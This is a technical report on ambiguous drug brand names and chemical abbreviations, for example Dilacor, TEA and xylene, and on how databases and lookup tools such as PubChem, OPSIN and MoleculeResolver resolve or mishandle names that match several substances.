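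The rise from 15 identical names to 27 shows that names with a second meaning kept appearing after the FDA's warning. It doesn't show that the problem grew, because the two comparisons used different databases and covered different sets of drugs. Reviewers could not have prevented all of these duplicates, since a foreign company may have adopted a name after the American product had it.

Only one pair of names has error reports. The errors may really be rare, since few people take an American prescription to a country where the brand name means a different drug. But they are also easy to miss, because they happen in a foreign pharmacy and a patient who receives a different drug for the same disease may never find out. The Dilacor error was discovered because too much digoxin makes people visibly ill within days, and a doctor then checked what the man was taking. The lack of reports for other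 pairs is therefore some evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many prescriptions people filled abroad.

Drugs with similar names can produce many more reports of confusion when they are sold in the same country. Lizano-Díez and colleagues describe Brintellix, a brand of the antidepressant vortioxetine, and Brilinta, a brand of ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots. The FDA received 50 reports of confusion between them in 21 months. In 12 cases, a pharmacy dispensed the wrong drug, although no patient took it. Brintellix's maker renamed it Trintellix in the United States in 2016 but not in Europe. Lizano-Díez and colleagues suspect that similar errors in Europe went unreported. But ticagrelor's European brand name is Brilique, so European pharmacists were not dealing with the same pair of names.

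### Which country, and when?

Adding a country to a brand name usually narrows down which drug it could mean, but a program has to choose the right country. In one case, a pharmacist at an American hospital received an order for "Cartia 100 mg" for a man from Israel who was about to be admitted. The pharmacist thought this meant Cartia XT, an American brand of diltiazem, and questioned the dose because the smallest capsule is 120 mg. The doctor insisted on 100 mg. When the man arrived, he had brought his own medicine, which was aspirin sold under the name Cartia in Israel.

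An American doctor had written that order in an American hospital, but the name came from a box that the man had bought in Israel, so interpreting it as an American brand would have identified the wrong drug. In the Dilacor case, the name came from an American prescription, and the mistake was to interpret it as a brand from the country where the pharmacist read it. The correct interpretation depends on where the writer got the name, which neither the user's current location nor the software's language setting reliably shows.

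Software that assumes the American meaning follows the most-common policy, often without its designers having chosen it. If it searches only American names, it misses the Italian Flomax and won't prompt the user to clarify. Tamsulosin will be right for nearly all American patients but wrong for an Italian visitor who takes morniflumate, so the average error rate can be low even when the rate among travellers and immigrants is high. A program that recorded the Israeli man's Cartia as diltiazem would check his other drugs for interactions with diltiazem, and could miss that he was taking aspirin when a surgeon needed to know his risk of bleeding.

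A better lookup needs the kind of detail recorded in WHODrug, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for coding the medicines in clinical trials and safety reports. WHODrug contained close to 500,000 unique medicine names in 2019. Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues (2020) explain in *WHODrug* that its records include the ingredient, form, strength, company and country of sale, which help users tell apart products with the same name. Each product also has an 11-character code. The first six characters identify the active ingredient or combination, the next two its variation, such as a particular salt, and the last three the name. The codes for Serbian and American Dilacor therefore differ in the first six characters.

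The date matters because names go out of use and companies sometimes reuse them. The FDA advises against giving a discontinued product's name to a different drug, because prescribers often keep using the old name for generic versions. EMA generally considers the risk of confusion negligible five years after a product loses its authorisation, though its reviewers can consider old information that patients may still find online. If a company reuses a name, a program that reads a ten-year-old medical record must use the name's meaning at that time. Even without reuse, a search limited to current American names would not find "Brintellix" in a record from 2015.

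In some countries, knowing where and when a brand name was used may not be enough to identify the drug. SpicyIP (2026) describes how companies in India, where doctors and patients identify drugs mainly by brand, extend an established brand name to products with different active ingredients. Global Health NOW (2024) reports that four companies in India use the name Medzole for four different ingredients. Plain Medzole is a sedative, Medzole-DSR treats acid reflux, and Medzole 400 is a deworming drug. The suffix is needed to tell these products apart, so a program that mistook "400" for a strength and removed it before searching would be left with the name of the sedative.

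### Will international product codes solve this?

In 2012, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published standards for the identification of medicinal products (IDMP). They provide for codes at several levels, including one for the substance, a second for the combination of substance, strength and dose form, and a third for the product as a particular company markets it in a particular jurisdiction. Serbian Dilacor would differ from American Dilacor XR at every level, but it would share the second code with other 0.25 mg digoxin tablets worldwide. A pharmacist abroad could use that code to find the right drug without relying on the brand name.

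Regulators are still putting the standards into practice. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA considers several of its existing codes compatible with them, including the National Drug Code for products. FDA's *Global IDMP Implementation* describes pilot projects with EMA and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. In Europe, recommendations from April 2025 call for companies to move their product data from an older format to the IDMP one, and EMA expects to shut down the old system on a fixed date without a transition period. EMA was still revising its instructions in August 2026, when it issued version 3.7 of the electronic submission chapter in *Product Management Services (PMS)* (2026).

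Elsewhere, regulators are adopting the standards on different timelines and at different levels of detail, so the same product can be represented differently in different regions, according to DIA Global Forum, a magazine for people who work in drug development. The form that European companies and regulators use to report side effects already has fields for the IDMP codes, but EMA explains that reporters enter free text until the codes are available. If a reporter enters only "Dilacor", the next reader still has the same four possible drugs to choose from.

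## What do "DCM" and "xylene" refer to in a laboratory?

On laboratory bottles and in protocols, "DCM" usually means dichloromethane, a common solvent that boils at about 40 °C. In cardiology, it means dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that stretches and weakens the heart. The letters also stand for a British bravery medal, a matrix that engineers use to describe rotation, and a method for interpreting brain scans. The file extension ".dcm" is used for medical images.

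Dichloromethane is the only chemical among these meanings, so "DCM" is not ambiguous as a chemical name, and a program can safely resolve it in a reagent list. The risk is greater when the term might not refer to a chemical. For example, software that extracts chemical exposures from medical records might find "family history of DCM". If its dictionary contains only chemicals, it will return dichloromethane without warning the user that the doctor meant heart disease.

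Chemists use "DCE" for both dichloroethane and dichloroethene. Dichloroethane has two isomers and dichloroethene has three, so "DCE" can refer to any of five compounds. One of them, 1,2-dichloroethane, is also called "ethylene dichloride", which chemists shorten to "EDC", and "EDC" has other meanings too.

### Abbreviations that fit two reagents

| Abbreviation | One meaning | Other chemical meanings |
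|---|---|---|
| EDC | ethylene dichloride, a solvent | a carbodiimide that helps join molecules together |
| TEA | triethylamine, a base | triethanolamine, also a base; tetraethylammonium, which blocks potassium channels |
| TCE | trichloroethylene, a solvent | 2,2,2-trichloroethanol, which makes proteins in a gel glow under ultraviolet light |
| TCEP | tris(2-carboxyethyl)phosphine, which breaks sulfur–sulfur bonds in proteins | tris(2-chloroethyl) phosphate, a flame retardant |
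| DMEA | dimethylethanolamine | dimethylethylamine; 2,5-dimethoxy-4-ethylamphetamine, a psychedelic drug |

The carbodiimide's full name is 1-ethyl-3-(3-dimethylaminopropyl)carbodiimide. It activates a carboxylic acid so that the acid will bond to an amine, and chemists typically use it in water at pH 4 to 6. "Add EDC at pH 5" therefore probably means the carbodiimide, while "dissolve in 50 mL of EDC" probably means the solvent. The unit alone is a weaker clue, because although laboratories usually weigh out the carbodiimide as its hydrochloride salt, a white solid, the salt-free form is an oil. A protocol that calls for a small volume could therefore mean either reagent. Toxicologists also use "EDC" for endocrine-disrupting chemicals, which are a class of substances rather than a single compound.

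Chlorinated solvents are prone to ambiguous abbreviations because one letter can stand for different parts of a name. In "TCE", the T can stand for "tri" or "tetra", and the E for "ethane", "ethylene" or "ethanol". Trichloroethylene is also called "Trichlor", which leaves out "ethylene", or "Tri", which leaves out "chloro" as well.

Some of the wrong choices would create safety or legal risks as well as spoil an experiment. A biochemist who orders TCEP to prepare proteins for a gel could receive a flame retardant that the European Union lists as a substance of very high concern because it is suspected of harming reproduction. An AI agent that picked the wrong meaning of "DMEA" could try to buy an illegal drug.

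### The wrong bottle of TEA

Triethylamine and triethanolamine are both colourless liquids and both bases, but they behave very differently.

| | Triethylamine | Triethanolamine |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number | 121-44-8 | 102-71-6 |
| Molar mass | 101.19 g/mol | 149.19 g/mol |
| Density | 0.726 g/mL | 1.124 g/mL |
| Boiling point | about 89 °C | about 335 °C |
| Texture and smell | thin, smells of fish and ammonia | thick, smells of ammonia |
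| Main hazards | flammable and corrosive | irritates the eyes |

Chemists often add triethylamine when they make an ester from an alcohol and an acid chloride, because it neutralises the hydrogen chloride that the reaction releases. Triethanolamine can neutralise it too, but each molecule has three hydroxyl groups (oxygen–hydrogen groups like the one in the alcohol), which also react with the acid chloride.

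Suppose a protocol calls for 10 millimoles each of an alcohol, an acid chloride and "TEA". The chemist calculates that 10 millimoles of triethylamine is 1.39 mL (1.01 g). If the bottle contains triethanolamine, 1.39 mL weighs 1.57 g, which is 10.5 millimoles. The amount of base is almost exactly right, so the chemist wouldn't notice the mistake from the quantity. But the triethanolamine also adds about 31.5 millimoles of hydroxyl groups, which compete with the alcohol's 10 millimoles, and much of the acid chloride may react with the triethanolamine instead of the alcohol.

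The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Manufacturers put triethanolamine in skin creams, and using triethylamine instead would expose people's skin to a corrosive, flammable liquid.

Physiologists use "TEA" for tetraethylammonium, an ion, so they buy it as a salt such as the chloride. Even "TEA chloride" is ambiguous, because it can mean tetraethylammonium chloride or triethylammonium chloride, the salt that forms when triethylamine neutralises hydrogen chloride. If a program prompts its user for the full name of the salt, the answer could still match both substances.

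### What is in a bottle of xylene?

Xylene is a ring of six carbon atoms with two methyl groups (CH₃) attached. The methyl groups can be next to each other (ortho-xylene), separated by one carbon (meta-xylene) or on opposite sides of the ring (para-xylene). Chemists shorten these names to o-, m- and p-xylene.

| Candidate | CAS number | Melting point | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| o-xylene | 95-47-6 | −24 °C | 144 °C |
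| m-xylene | 108-38-3 | −48 °C | 139 °C |
| p-xylene | 106-42-3 | 13 °C | 138 °C |
| mixed xylenes | 1330-20-7 | depends on the proportions | depends on the proportions |

Melting point is the easiest way to tell p-xylene from the other two isomers, because pure p-xylene freezes in a refrigerator and the others stay liquid. Boiling point is much less useful for separating p-xylene from m-xylene, since they boil less than 1 °C apart.

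Most commercial xylene is a mixture of the three isomers, and it often also contains ethylbenzene. Ethylbenzene has the same formula as the xylenes, C₈H₁₀, but has a single two-carbon group on the ring instead of two methyl groups. *Xylenes (CASRN 1330-20-7)*, a health assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses "xylenes" to mean the three isomers plus ethylbenzene. m-Xylene commonly makes up 40% to 77% of the mixture, and the other three compounds each make up roughly 20% or less.

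The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) has described the mixture in several ways. Its *Public Health Statement* uses "xylene", "xylenes" and "total xylenes" interchangeably for the three isomers, and "mixed xylene" for a product that usually also contains 6% to 15% ethylbenzene. Its *Toxicological Profile for Xylene* (2007) puts the ethylbenzene in commercial xylene at less than 20%. ATSDR released a new profile in 2026. *Toxicological Profile for Xylenes Available from ATSDR* (2026), a news item from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes commercial xylene as typically a mixture of the three isomers and doesn't mention ethylbenzene. AIHA's *ATSDR Allows More Time for Comments on Draft Toxicological Profile for Xylenes* (2026) reports that the new profile was still a draft in August, when ATSDR extended the comment period to September 2. A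 lookup for "xylene" therefore has at least four candidates (the three isomers and their mixture), or five if mixtures with and without ethylbenzene count separately.

### Why the most common isomer can be the wrong answer

A program that treats "xylene" as a choice among three isomers will probably choose m-xylene, because it's the largest part of the usual mixture. But a technician who asks for xylene to thin paint means the mixture. m-Xylene would probably thin the paint just as well, but the technician would receive a product nobody had asked for, probably at a higher price, because the manufacturer has to separate it from the other isomers.

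The error also affects the laboratory's records. NOAA's *Xylene, [Mixed Isomers]*, an entry in a US government database for chemical spill responders, lists the smallest spill that must be reported as 100 pounds for the mixture and for p-xylene, but 1,000 pounds for m-xylene and o-xylene. If a company's software recorded its mixed xylenes as m-xylene, it would treat a 500-pound spill as too small to report. A hazard lookup for m-xylene would also leave out ethylbenzene, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The agency found the evidence on xylenes too weak to classify them.

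For many purposes, the proportions of the isomers hardly matter. EPA (2016) lists solvents for paints and coatings among the uses of mixed xylenes, along with blending into gasoline. But plastics manufacturers need p-xylene, whose two methyl groups they oxidise to make terephthalic acid for polyester fibre and drinks bottles. The acid groups must be on opposite sides of the ring, so m-xylene would give a different acid. Choosing m-xylene because it is the most common isomer is therefore wrong for both the paint shop and the polyester plant.

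Toxicologists need to know the isomer of xylene only for some purposes. ATSDR reports that p-xylene damaged rats' hearing more than the other isomers did, but that the ranking of the isomers changed from one kind of harm to another. It therefore based each of its exposure limits on the most sensitive effect of any isomer or of the mixture, and applied the limit to all of them. A program can return the right limit even if the user doesn't specify which xylene they meant, but it needs to keep the isomers apart when collecting studies of hearing damage.

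Databases can also blur the distinction between the xylene mixture and its isomers. The synonyms on NOAA's page for the mixture include "o-xylene", "m-xylene" and "p-xylene", so a text search for one isomer can lead to the mixture's record. A reader looking for the melting point of p-xylene would find none there, because a mixture of variable composition has no single melting point. NOAA does give a concentration that is immediately dangerous to life or health, 900 parts per million, but takes it from a reference entry for o-xylene. That number may be adequate for an emergency, but a program that copied the page without the source notes would lose the information about which substance each value describes.

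### A catalogue page with the wrong structure

*CAS RN 1330-20-7*, a catalogue page from the laboratory supplier Fisher Scientific, lists 13 products under the CAS number of the xylene mixture. Eleven have no structure, but two have the structure of m-xylene, a single isomer. One of the two is a technical-grade xylene. The other, a product for biochemistry and histology (the study of tissue under a microscope), is described as "mixed isomers with ethylbenzene", which contradicts the structure beside it.

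The structure fields for these two products give the name "1,3-xylene", another name for m-xylene, and the InChIKey IVSZLXZYQVIEFR-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The *M-xylene* record in PubChemLite, a chemical database, has the same key. Its SMILES string lists the atoms in a different order from Fisher Scientific's but describes the same molecule. The key for PubChemLite's *O-xylene*, CTQNGGLPUBDAKN-UHFFFAOYSA-N, differs only in the first block, because the atoms connect differently.

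A simple consistency check would miss the error because the formula and molecular weight that the catalogue gives for the histology product, C₈H₁₀ and 106.17, are correct for the mixture. All three xylenes and ethylbenzene share them. To detect the conflict, a program would have to look up the CAS number that belongs to the InChIKey, 108-38-3, and compare it with the one on the page.

The purity figure makes a misreading more likely. The histology product is "Xylenes, 99%", and a program that combined this with "1,3-xylene" could conclude that the bottle contains 99% m-xylene. The percentage in such products normally covers all the isomers together, and another product on the page counts "isomers plus ethylbenzene" in its assay. If the bottle is within EPA's range for commercial xylenes, it contains 40% to 77% m-xylene.

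Fisher Scientific doesn't explain how the structure got there. Perhaps its software requires one molecule for each product, and a person or an automatic import filled the field with the main ingredient.

No InChIKey could have described the bottle properly. SMILES can combine several molecules in one string by separating them with dots, and InChI can also combine separate molecules, but neither records the percentage of each, so a mixture with 45% m-xylene and another with 75% would get the same code. An ordinary structure code also can't represent "xylene, any isomer", because it has to attach the second methyl group to a particular carbon. A program can store the mixture under its CAS number and leave the structure blank, as the catalogue does for the other 11 products, or it can store a list of components with a percentage range for each.

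### Hexanes and xylidine

In some group names, only the plural ending shows that the substance is a mixture. Chemists use "hexanes" for a solvent that contains straight-chain n-hexane and its branched isomers. "Hexane" usually means n-hexane alone, which can damage the nerves after long exposure. Many search programs remove plural endings before matching, and a program that shortens "hexanes" to "hexane" replaces the name of a mixture with the name of one compound.

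Keeping the plural "xylenes" doesn't always help, because suppliers use it inconsistently. Fisher Scientific sells three of its 13 xylene products as "xylene" and ten as "xylenes", all under the same CAS number.

"Xylidine" has more possible meanings than "xylene". It can refer to any of six isomers, each a xylene with an added amine group, or to a mixture of them. The mixture has its own CAS number, 1300-73-8. Dye manufacturers may be able to use mixed isomers, but a chemist making the local anaesthetic lidocaine needs 2,6-xylidine. A program given only the name "xylidine" has seven possible matches, and no general rule about mixtures or common isomers will suit every user.

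### When the missing word is a salt or a hydrate

Copper sulfate comes as an anhydrous (water-free) powder and as blue crystals of the pentahydrate, which contain five water molecules for each unit of copper sulfate. Their CAS numbers are 7758-98-7 and 7758-99-8, respectively. If a protocol lists only "copper sulfate", the reader has to work out which form to weigh.

To make one litre of a 0.1 mol/L solution, a chemist needs 0.1 mol of copper sulfate:

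- anhydrous: 0.1 mol × 159.6 g/mol = 15.96 g
- pentahydrate: 0.1 mol × 249.7 g/mol = 24.97 g

If the chemist weighs 15.96 g of the pentahydrate when the writer meant the anhydrous powder, the solution contains 15.96 ÷ 249.7 = 0.064 mol, 36% too little. The reverse mistake, weighing 24.97 g of the anhydrous powder instead of the pentahydrate, gives 0.156 mol, 56% too much. A protocol that gives the target concentration instead of a weight avoids the problem, as long as the chemist uses the molar mass on the bottle.

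European law treats the two forms as one substance for some purposes. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says in its *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023) that a registration of anhydrous copper sulfate also covers the pentahydrate. (REACH is the EU's regulation on registering chemicals, and CLP its regulation on classifying and labelling them.) But ECHA treats an acid or base and its salt as different substances, and also separates the sodium salt of an acid from the potassium salt.

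These legal boundaries don't match the size of the weighing error. The protein reagent TCEP has a molar mass of 250.19 g/mol, but laboratories often buy it as the hydrochloride, at 286.65 g/mol. A chemist who weighs out 2.50 g of the hydrochloride, thinking it is the salt-free form, gets 8.7 millimoles instead of 10, a shortfall of 13%. Confusing the two forms of copper sulfate causes a much larger error, yet ECHA's rule separates a base from its salt and groups a hydrate with the anhydrous form. Software that takes its substance list from a regulator therefore needs an extra field for the hydrate before anyone uses it to calculate weights.

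### Rules for naming mixtures

A safety data sheet describes a chemical's hazards, and section 3 covers its composition. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires the supplier of a single substance to give its chemical name, common name, synonyms, CAS number and other unique identifiers. The supplier must also list any impurities or stabilisers that are themselves hazardous and contribute to the product's hazard classification.

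For a mixture, the supplier must name the ingredients that count as health hazards and exceed set concentration limits, according to an OSHA brief on the University of Kentucky's website. An earlier version of OSHA's rule required each one's name and concentration. The current text, reproduced by the company Interactive Learning Paradigms, also requires a CAS number or another unique identifier, which makes it easier for a program to match the ingredients. Suppliers may give a range instead of an exact percentage, and they can withhold some details as trade secrets. A buyer can therefore learn from a data sheet whether a bottle of xylene contains ethylbenzene, but may not learn the exact proportions.

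ECHA's guidance bases the name on the composition:

- If one compound makes up at least 80% of the weight, the substance takes that compound's name, and the rest counts as impurities.
- If several compounds each make up at least 10% but less than 80%, the name is "reaction mass of" followed by those compounds.
- Compounds below 10% don't appear in the name.

ECHA uses xylene to illustrate these rules. A product with 91% m-xylene and 5% o-xylene is named "m-xylene". One with 50% m-xylene, 45% o-xylene and 5% p-xylene is named "reaction mass of m-xylene and o-xylene". A company can depart from the thresholds if it justifies doing so. For example, a product that typically contains 85% o-xylene can keep the name "o-xylene" even if some batches fall to 65%. Commercial xylenes with 40% to 77% m-xylene are below the 80% threshold, so a supplier following ECHA's general rule would not name them after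 m-xylene alone.

A "reaction mass" name gives the compounds present in significant amounts, but not their proportions. Since 2011, ECHA has recommended listing the compounds alphabetically so that readers cannot infer the proportions from the order. The name also depends partly on how the product was made, so two bottles with the same contents can have different regulatory identities. If a chemical process produces several isomers together, the company registers the result as one substance, but if the company makes the isomers separately and blends them, ECHA regards the product as a mixture and the company registers each isomer.

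If a name doesn't specify which of two mirror-image forms it means, ECHA assumes an equal mixture of both, but if it doesn't specify the shape of a carbon chain, ECHA assumes only the straight form. A program that interprets these names has to apply the right convention to each.

Even a precise regulatory name may not come with a CAS number. ECHA's *Decision on a Compliance Check* concerns a registered substance called "reaction mass of ethylbenzene and m-xylene and p-xylene". Its EU list number is 905-562-9, but the entry for its CAS number is "NS". A purchasing program that accepts only CAS numbers would have to leave the field empty or substitute 1330-20-7, which also covers mixtures with plenty of o-xylene.

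## How often does a lookup return several substances, and what do databases do then?

Chemical databases often attach one name to several structures. Akhondi and colleagues measured how often this happens in eight databases they downloaded in February 2013. These included PubChem, a public collection run by the US National Institutes of Health, and DrugBank, a much smaller database of medicines.

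The researchers collected every label in the name fields, including brand names, nonproprietary names, research codes and CAS numbers, and used two programs to remove systematic names. They then converted the structures attached to each remaining label to InChI, and counted the label as ambiguous if it had more than one InChI. This count includes clerical errors, such as a name attached to the wrong compound, as well as names that correctly refer to several substances.

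| Database | Distinct names | Names with several structures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Metabolome Database | 173,455 | 26,430 | 15.2% |
| Therapeutic Target Database | 100,570 | 4,607 | 4.6% |
| ChEMBL | 26,910 | 1,050 | 3.9% |
| NCGC Pharmaceutical Collection | 112,717 | 3,455 | 3.1% |
| ChemSpider | 9,691,277 | 245,541 | 2.5% |
| ChEBI | 41,023 | 827 | 2.0% |
| PubChem | 14,937,728 | 201,621 | 1.3% |
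| DrugBank | 26,759 | 20 | 0.1% |

The median share across the nine databases was 2.5%, counting a partly hand-checked subset of ChemSpider as the ninth. The subset's share was 0.6%, and it would have been only 0.7% without the checking.

The Human Metabolome Database has the highest share partly because it contains many names for groups of compounds. A triglyceride is glycerol joined to three fatty acids, and each combination of fatty acids is a different compound, which is why "triglyceride" has so many structures there. Another 175 names in this database have more than 100 structures each. The researchers tried ignoring differences in charge, isotopes and stereochemistry, but the share stayed at 15.2%. They suggest that databases could remove such names. A user who searched for "triglyceride" would then find nothing, so it may be better to keep the name and mark it as a class of compounds.

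### Names that two databases share

The share of ambiguous names is much higher among names that appear in two databases. Akhondi and colleagues compared the databases in pairs and counted a shared name as ambiguous if its structures differed between the two, or if either database had several structures for it. The share ranged from 17.7% for PubChem and ChemSpider to 60.2% for ChemSpider and the NCGC Pharmaceutical Collection, with a median of 40.3%.

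Part of the increase comes from which names two databases share. DrugBank and PubChem shared 24,929 names, which is 93% of DrugBank's names but only 0.17% of PubChem's. About 9,800 of these (39.4%) already had several structures within one of the two databases. Nearly all of them must have had several structures in PubChem, because DrugBank had only 20 such names. PubChem's names for known drugs were therefore roughly 30 times as likely to have several structures as its names in general, most of which are obscure.

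Other shared names match one structure in each database, but the two structures differ. Of the names shared by DrugBank and the NCGC collection, 21.9% were ambiguous, but only 2.0% matched several structures within either database.

Stereochemistry accounts for much of the disagreement. When the researchers ignored it, the share of ambiguous names fell by a median of 13.7 percentage points, leaving a median of 25.4%. The largest drop, from 44.4% to 21.2%, came when comparing the Human Metabolome Database with the NCGC collection. Removing small fragments, such as the sodium in a salt, had a smaller effect overall (4.9 points) but mattered most for ChEBI and ChEMBL, where the share fell from 39.5% to 22.0%.

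These reductions help explain the disagreement, but ignoring stereochemistry isn't a safe way to resolve names. Sometimes one database leaves out a detail that the other includes, but in other cases that detail separates two drugs, such as ofloxacin and levofloxacin, and a program that ignored it would treat them as the same.

### Why these are not error rates

Neither 2.5% nor 40.3% is the share of lookups that go wrong. The expected share of wrong lookups is

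wrong share = Σ q(n) × e(n)

where q(n) is the fraction of all lookups that use name n, and e(n) is the chance that the program picks the wrong substance for that name. Akhondi and colleagues gave every distinct name the same weight, however often people use it, and did not measure e(n).

Suppose a database has 1,000 names, and 25 of them (2.5%) each match several structures. If those 25 names account for 40% of lookups and the program picks the wrong structure in a fifth of those lookups, 8% of all lookups go wrong. If they account for 1% of lookups, 0.2% go wrong.

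The first case may be closer to how people use PubChem. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing*, report that people searching by name most often use common names such as "glucose" or brand names such as "Lipitor". Many of the organisations that send data to PubChem also use these names, so there are more chances for the same name to be attached to different structures. "Lipitor" can lead to atorvastatin calcium, the actual ingredient, or to atorvastatin alone, though the difference matters only for some tasks.

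The share of names that match several compounds also depends on which names are counted. In PubChem's data from June 2017, 900,753 names matched more than one compound. That is 0.7% of all 137.6 million names, but 11% of the 7.9 million names that occurred more than once. Most of the names that occurred only once were catalogue codes, record numbers and long systematic names, which people rarely type.

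### How PubChem filters names

PubChem has separate collections for substances and compounds. Each Substance record contains what one depositor (a company, laboratory or database) submitted, including the depositor's names for the substance. PubChem's software extracts the distinct structures from these records and stores them in the Compound collection.

Since 2011, PubChem has used a vote among depositors to decide which names to show for each compound. Kim and colleagues describe how the software handles a name with several structures:

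1. It gives each depositor one vote. If a depositor has used the name for several structures, at least 60% of that depositor's entries must agree, or its vote doesn't count.
2. It looks for a structure that at least 60% of the voting depositors chose.
3. If there isn't one, it repeats the vote with looser definitions of "the same structure". These can ignore isotopes or stereochemistry, or compare only the main component of a salt or mixture. There are six definitions in all.
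4. If the depositors don't agree under any definition, it removes the name from the Compound collection's filtered list.

Suppose five depositors use the same drug name. Two attach it to a structure without stereochemistry, two to one mirror-image form, and one to the other. No exact structure gets more than 40% of the votes, but all five agree once the software ignores stereochemistry. The name therefore passes the filter but still leads to three compounds.

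According to the published counts, the filter assigned 395,914 (44%) of the 900,753 names with several compounds to one compound, removed 226,814 (25%) and left 278,025 (31%) with several. For 174,717 of these, depositors agreed only after the software ignored stereochemistry and isotopes. For another 93,566, they agreed only on the main component. "Vitamin B12" still led to 22 compounds, including some mixtures that contain the vitamin.

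Depositors also enter text that is not a name. "N/A" appeared in 6,869 substance records and "NA" in 7,081, where it usually meant "not available" but sometimes meant sodium. Kim and colleagues filter out the names of plants, proteins and chemical classes such as "ketones", but warn that short names can have legitimate meanings in several fields, as when "DNA" stands for dinitroaniline.

Akhondi and colleagues took PubChem's names from the Substance collection, so their figures don't reflect the filter. A search of the Compound collection would have returned several structures less often than the 1.3% they found. But a single result from the filtered list doesn't show that a name has only one meaning, because the filter may have removed the others. A program that needs every candidate can search the unfiltered Substance names, although it will also find more mistakes.

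When someone reports an error, staff can override the vote by adding the correct pairing to a "white list" or, if they don't know the right structure, by blocking the wrong pairing. According to *2D and 3D coordinates*, in the documentation for the Python library PubChemPy, a search for "glucose" used to return four records with different stereochemistry but now returns one that PubChem's staff chose. This is convenient for most users, but a program receives the same kind of answer as it would for an unambiguous name.

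### What other services return

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs a service that converts names and other identifiers into structures. According to NCI's *Chemical Identifier Resolver*, a program puts the name and the requested format into a web address and usually receives the answer as plain text. According to the documentation for CIRpy, a Python library for this service, the service first sends a name to OPSIN, a program that builds structures from systematic names. The service searches its own name index only if OPSIN fails. If OPSIN can interpret a name, the user won't see any other substances listed under that name in the index.

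Users can also choose which part of the NCI service to search. *cir query*, a help page for a function in the R programming language, lists OPSIN, NCI's own index and ChemSpider among the options. A program could query each separately and compare the structures they return.

OPSIN can return a structure in several formats, along with a status, a message and, when applicable, warnings. A program that reads only the structure will miss any warnings. OPSIN works from naming rules, so it is most useful for systematic names and can't determine which drug a doctor meant by "MTX".

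In RxNorm, names that the editors consider too ambiguous have a code but no normalized name, so a program that uses RxNorm has to check for both.

| Service | What a program or user receives | How ambiguity can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem, searched by a program | One or more compound numbers | The filter or staff may have removed other meanings |
| PubChem's website | A list of records, often with a "Best Match" at the top | The user may open only the top record |
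| NCI resolver | The structure in the requested format, usually as plain text | If OPSIN succeeds, the service does not search its name index |
| OPSIN | One structure, with any warnings in a separate field | The program may not read the warnings |
| RxNorm | A code, with no normalized name if the name is too ambiguous | The program may check only for a code |

The National Library of Medicine's training exercise *Text Searching in PubChem* shows the "Best Match", using sodium hydroxide as its example. Other results are visible below it, but users won't see them if a program passes on only the top record.

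### Keeping only the first result

The active ingredient in the painkiller Aleve is naproxen sodium. In IUPAC's teaching notebook *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST*, an exact search for "aleve" returns three compounds in this order: naproxen, naproxen sodium and the naproxen ion. A program that keeps only the first result gets naproxen instead of the salt in the product, which would mislead a chemist who used that result to weigh out the powder.

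In IUPAC's copy of the notebook *Accessing PubChem through PUG-REST*, a search for names that contain "aleve" returns seven compounds, with naproxen sodium first. The list also includes diclofenac sodium, a different painkiller, because one of its names is "Aleve Arthritis Pain Gel". In another copy of the notebook, the same search returns six compounds, without diclofenac, and the first is a combination of naproxen sodium and a decongestant. A program that kept only the first result would therefore have identified a different product depending on when someone ran it.

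This shortcut is easy to find in published code. A function in the lecture notes *Chemical Structure Identifier* takes the first compound number from PubChem's list and uses it to look up the systematic name and InChIKey. It reports an error if the list is empty, but not if it has several entries. *pubchem pugrest*, a set of lookup instructions for AI agents, has a function that returns synonyms for only the first record. An agent that looked up "aleve" with this function would get no indication that PubChem had found other compounds.

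The shortcut can also make two services appear to agree. In the 2013 data, "ofloxacin" had one structure in ChEMBL and two in the Human Metabolome Database (records HMDB01929 and HMDB15296). Only the HMDB15296 structure matched ChEMBL's.

| What the program keeps | Comparison with ChEMBL |
|---|---|
| Both metabolome records | One matches and one does not |
| HMDB15296 only | The two databases appear to agree |
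| HMDB01929 only | The two databases appear to disagree completely |

If a program keeps only one record, its answer is misleading in either case and depends on the order of the records. Comparing two services helps only if the program keeps every result from each.

The fix is simple because the program only has to count the results before choosing one. Some lookup libraries already let programmers decide whether to return every match, keep the first, ask the user or return nothing.

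### Cross-checking between services

Müller (2025), in *How to crack a SMILES*, describes a program called MoleculeResolver that compares answers automatically. Müller, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, designed it to query up to nine services and convert their answers to a standard form of SMILES. If the structures differ, the program tries these steps in order:

1. Choose the structure that the most services returned, provided that enough of them agree. The user can set the minimum.
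2. If the structures differ only in stereochemistry, choose the more detailed one.
3. If the user searched by name, choose OPSIN's structure.
4. Use OPSIN to check whether the names in each record match its structure, and choose a structure if it is the only consistent one.
5. Choose the structure whose SMILES string comes first in alphabetical order.

The second step could fail for ofloxacin. If one service returned a structure without stereochemistry and another returned levofloxacin, the program would choose levofloxacin because its structure has more detail.

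The last step makes the program return the same answer every time, but the sort order has no chemical meaning. Suppose three services each return a different isomer for "xylene" and the earlier steps don't decide between them. The standard strings are Cc1ccccc1C for o-xylene, Cc1cccc(C)c1 for m-xylene and Cc1ccc(C)cc1 for p-xylene. The program would choose p-xylene, because "(" sorts before "c". It can warn the user that the choice was a guess, but only if someone has turned the warning on.

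Müller tested the program on four sets of compounds with reference structures, including one with 6,006 names and another with 35,305. He measured precision (the share of returned structures that were correct) and recall (the share of expected structures that the program found). Requiring more services to agree raised precision but lowered recall. For names, recall fell roughly linearly with the number of services required. CAS numbers did better, with generally high consistency across up to three databases.

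Stereochemistry again caused disagreement. With only one cross-check, the minimum, precision was about 5% to 6% lower when a structure also had to match the reference's stereochemistry. The difference shrank as more services had to agree. Searching for several names of the same compound raised recall by more than 10% but slightly lowered precision.

In every set, the combined search had the best overall score, which balances precision and recall. This is good evidence that cross-checking helps with ordinary names, but weaker evidence that it helps with ambiguous ones. Müller removed mixtures and duplicate entries from the test sets, so a name like "xylene" was unlikely to be tested as a mixture. He also built the largest set from CAS Common Chemistry, one of the services MoleculeResolver searches.

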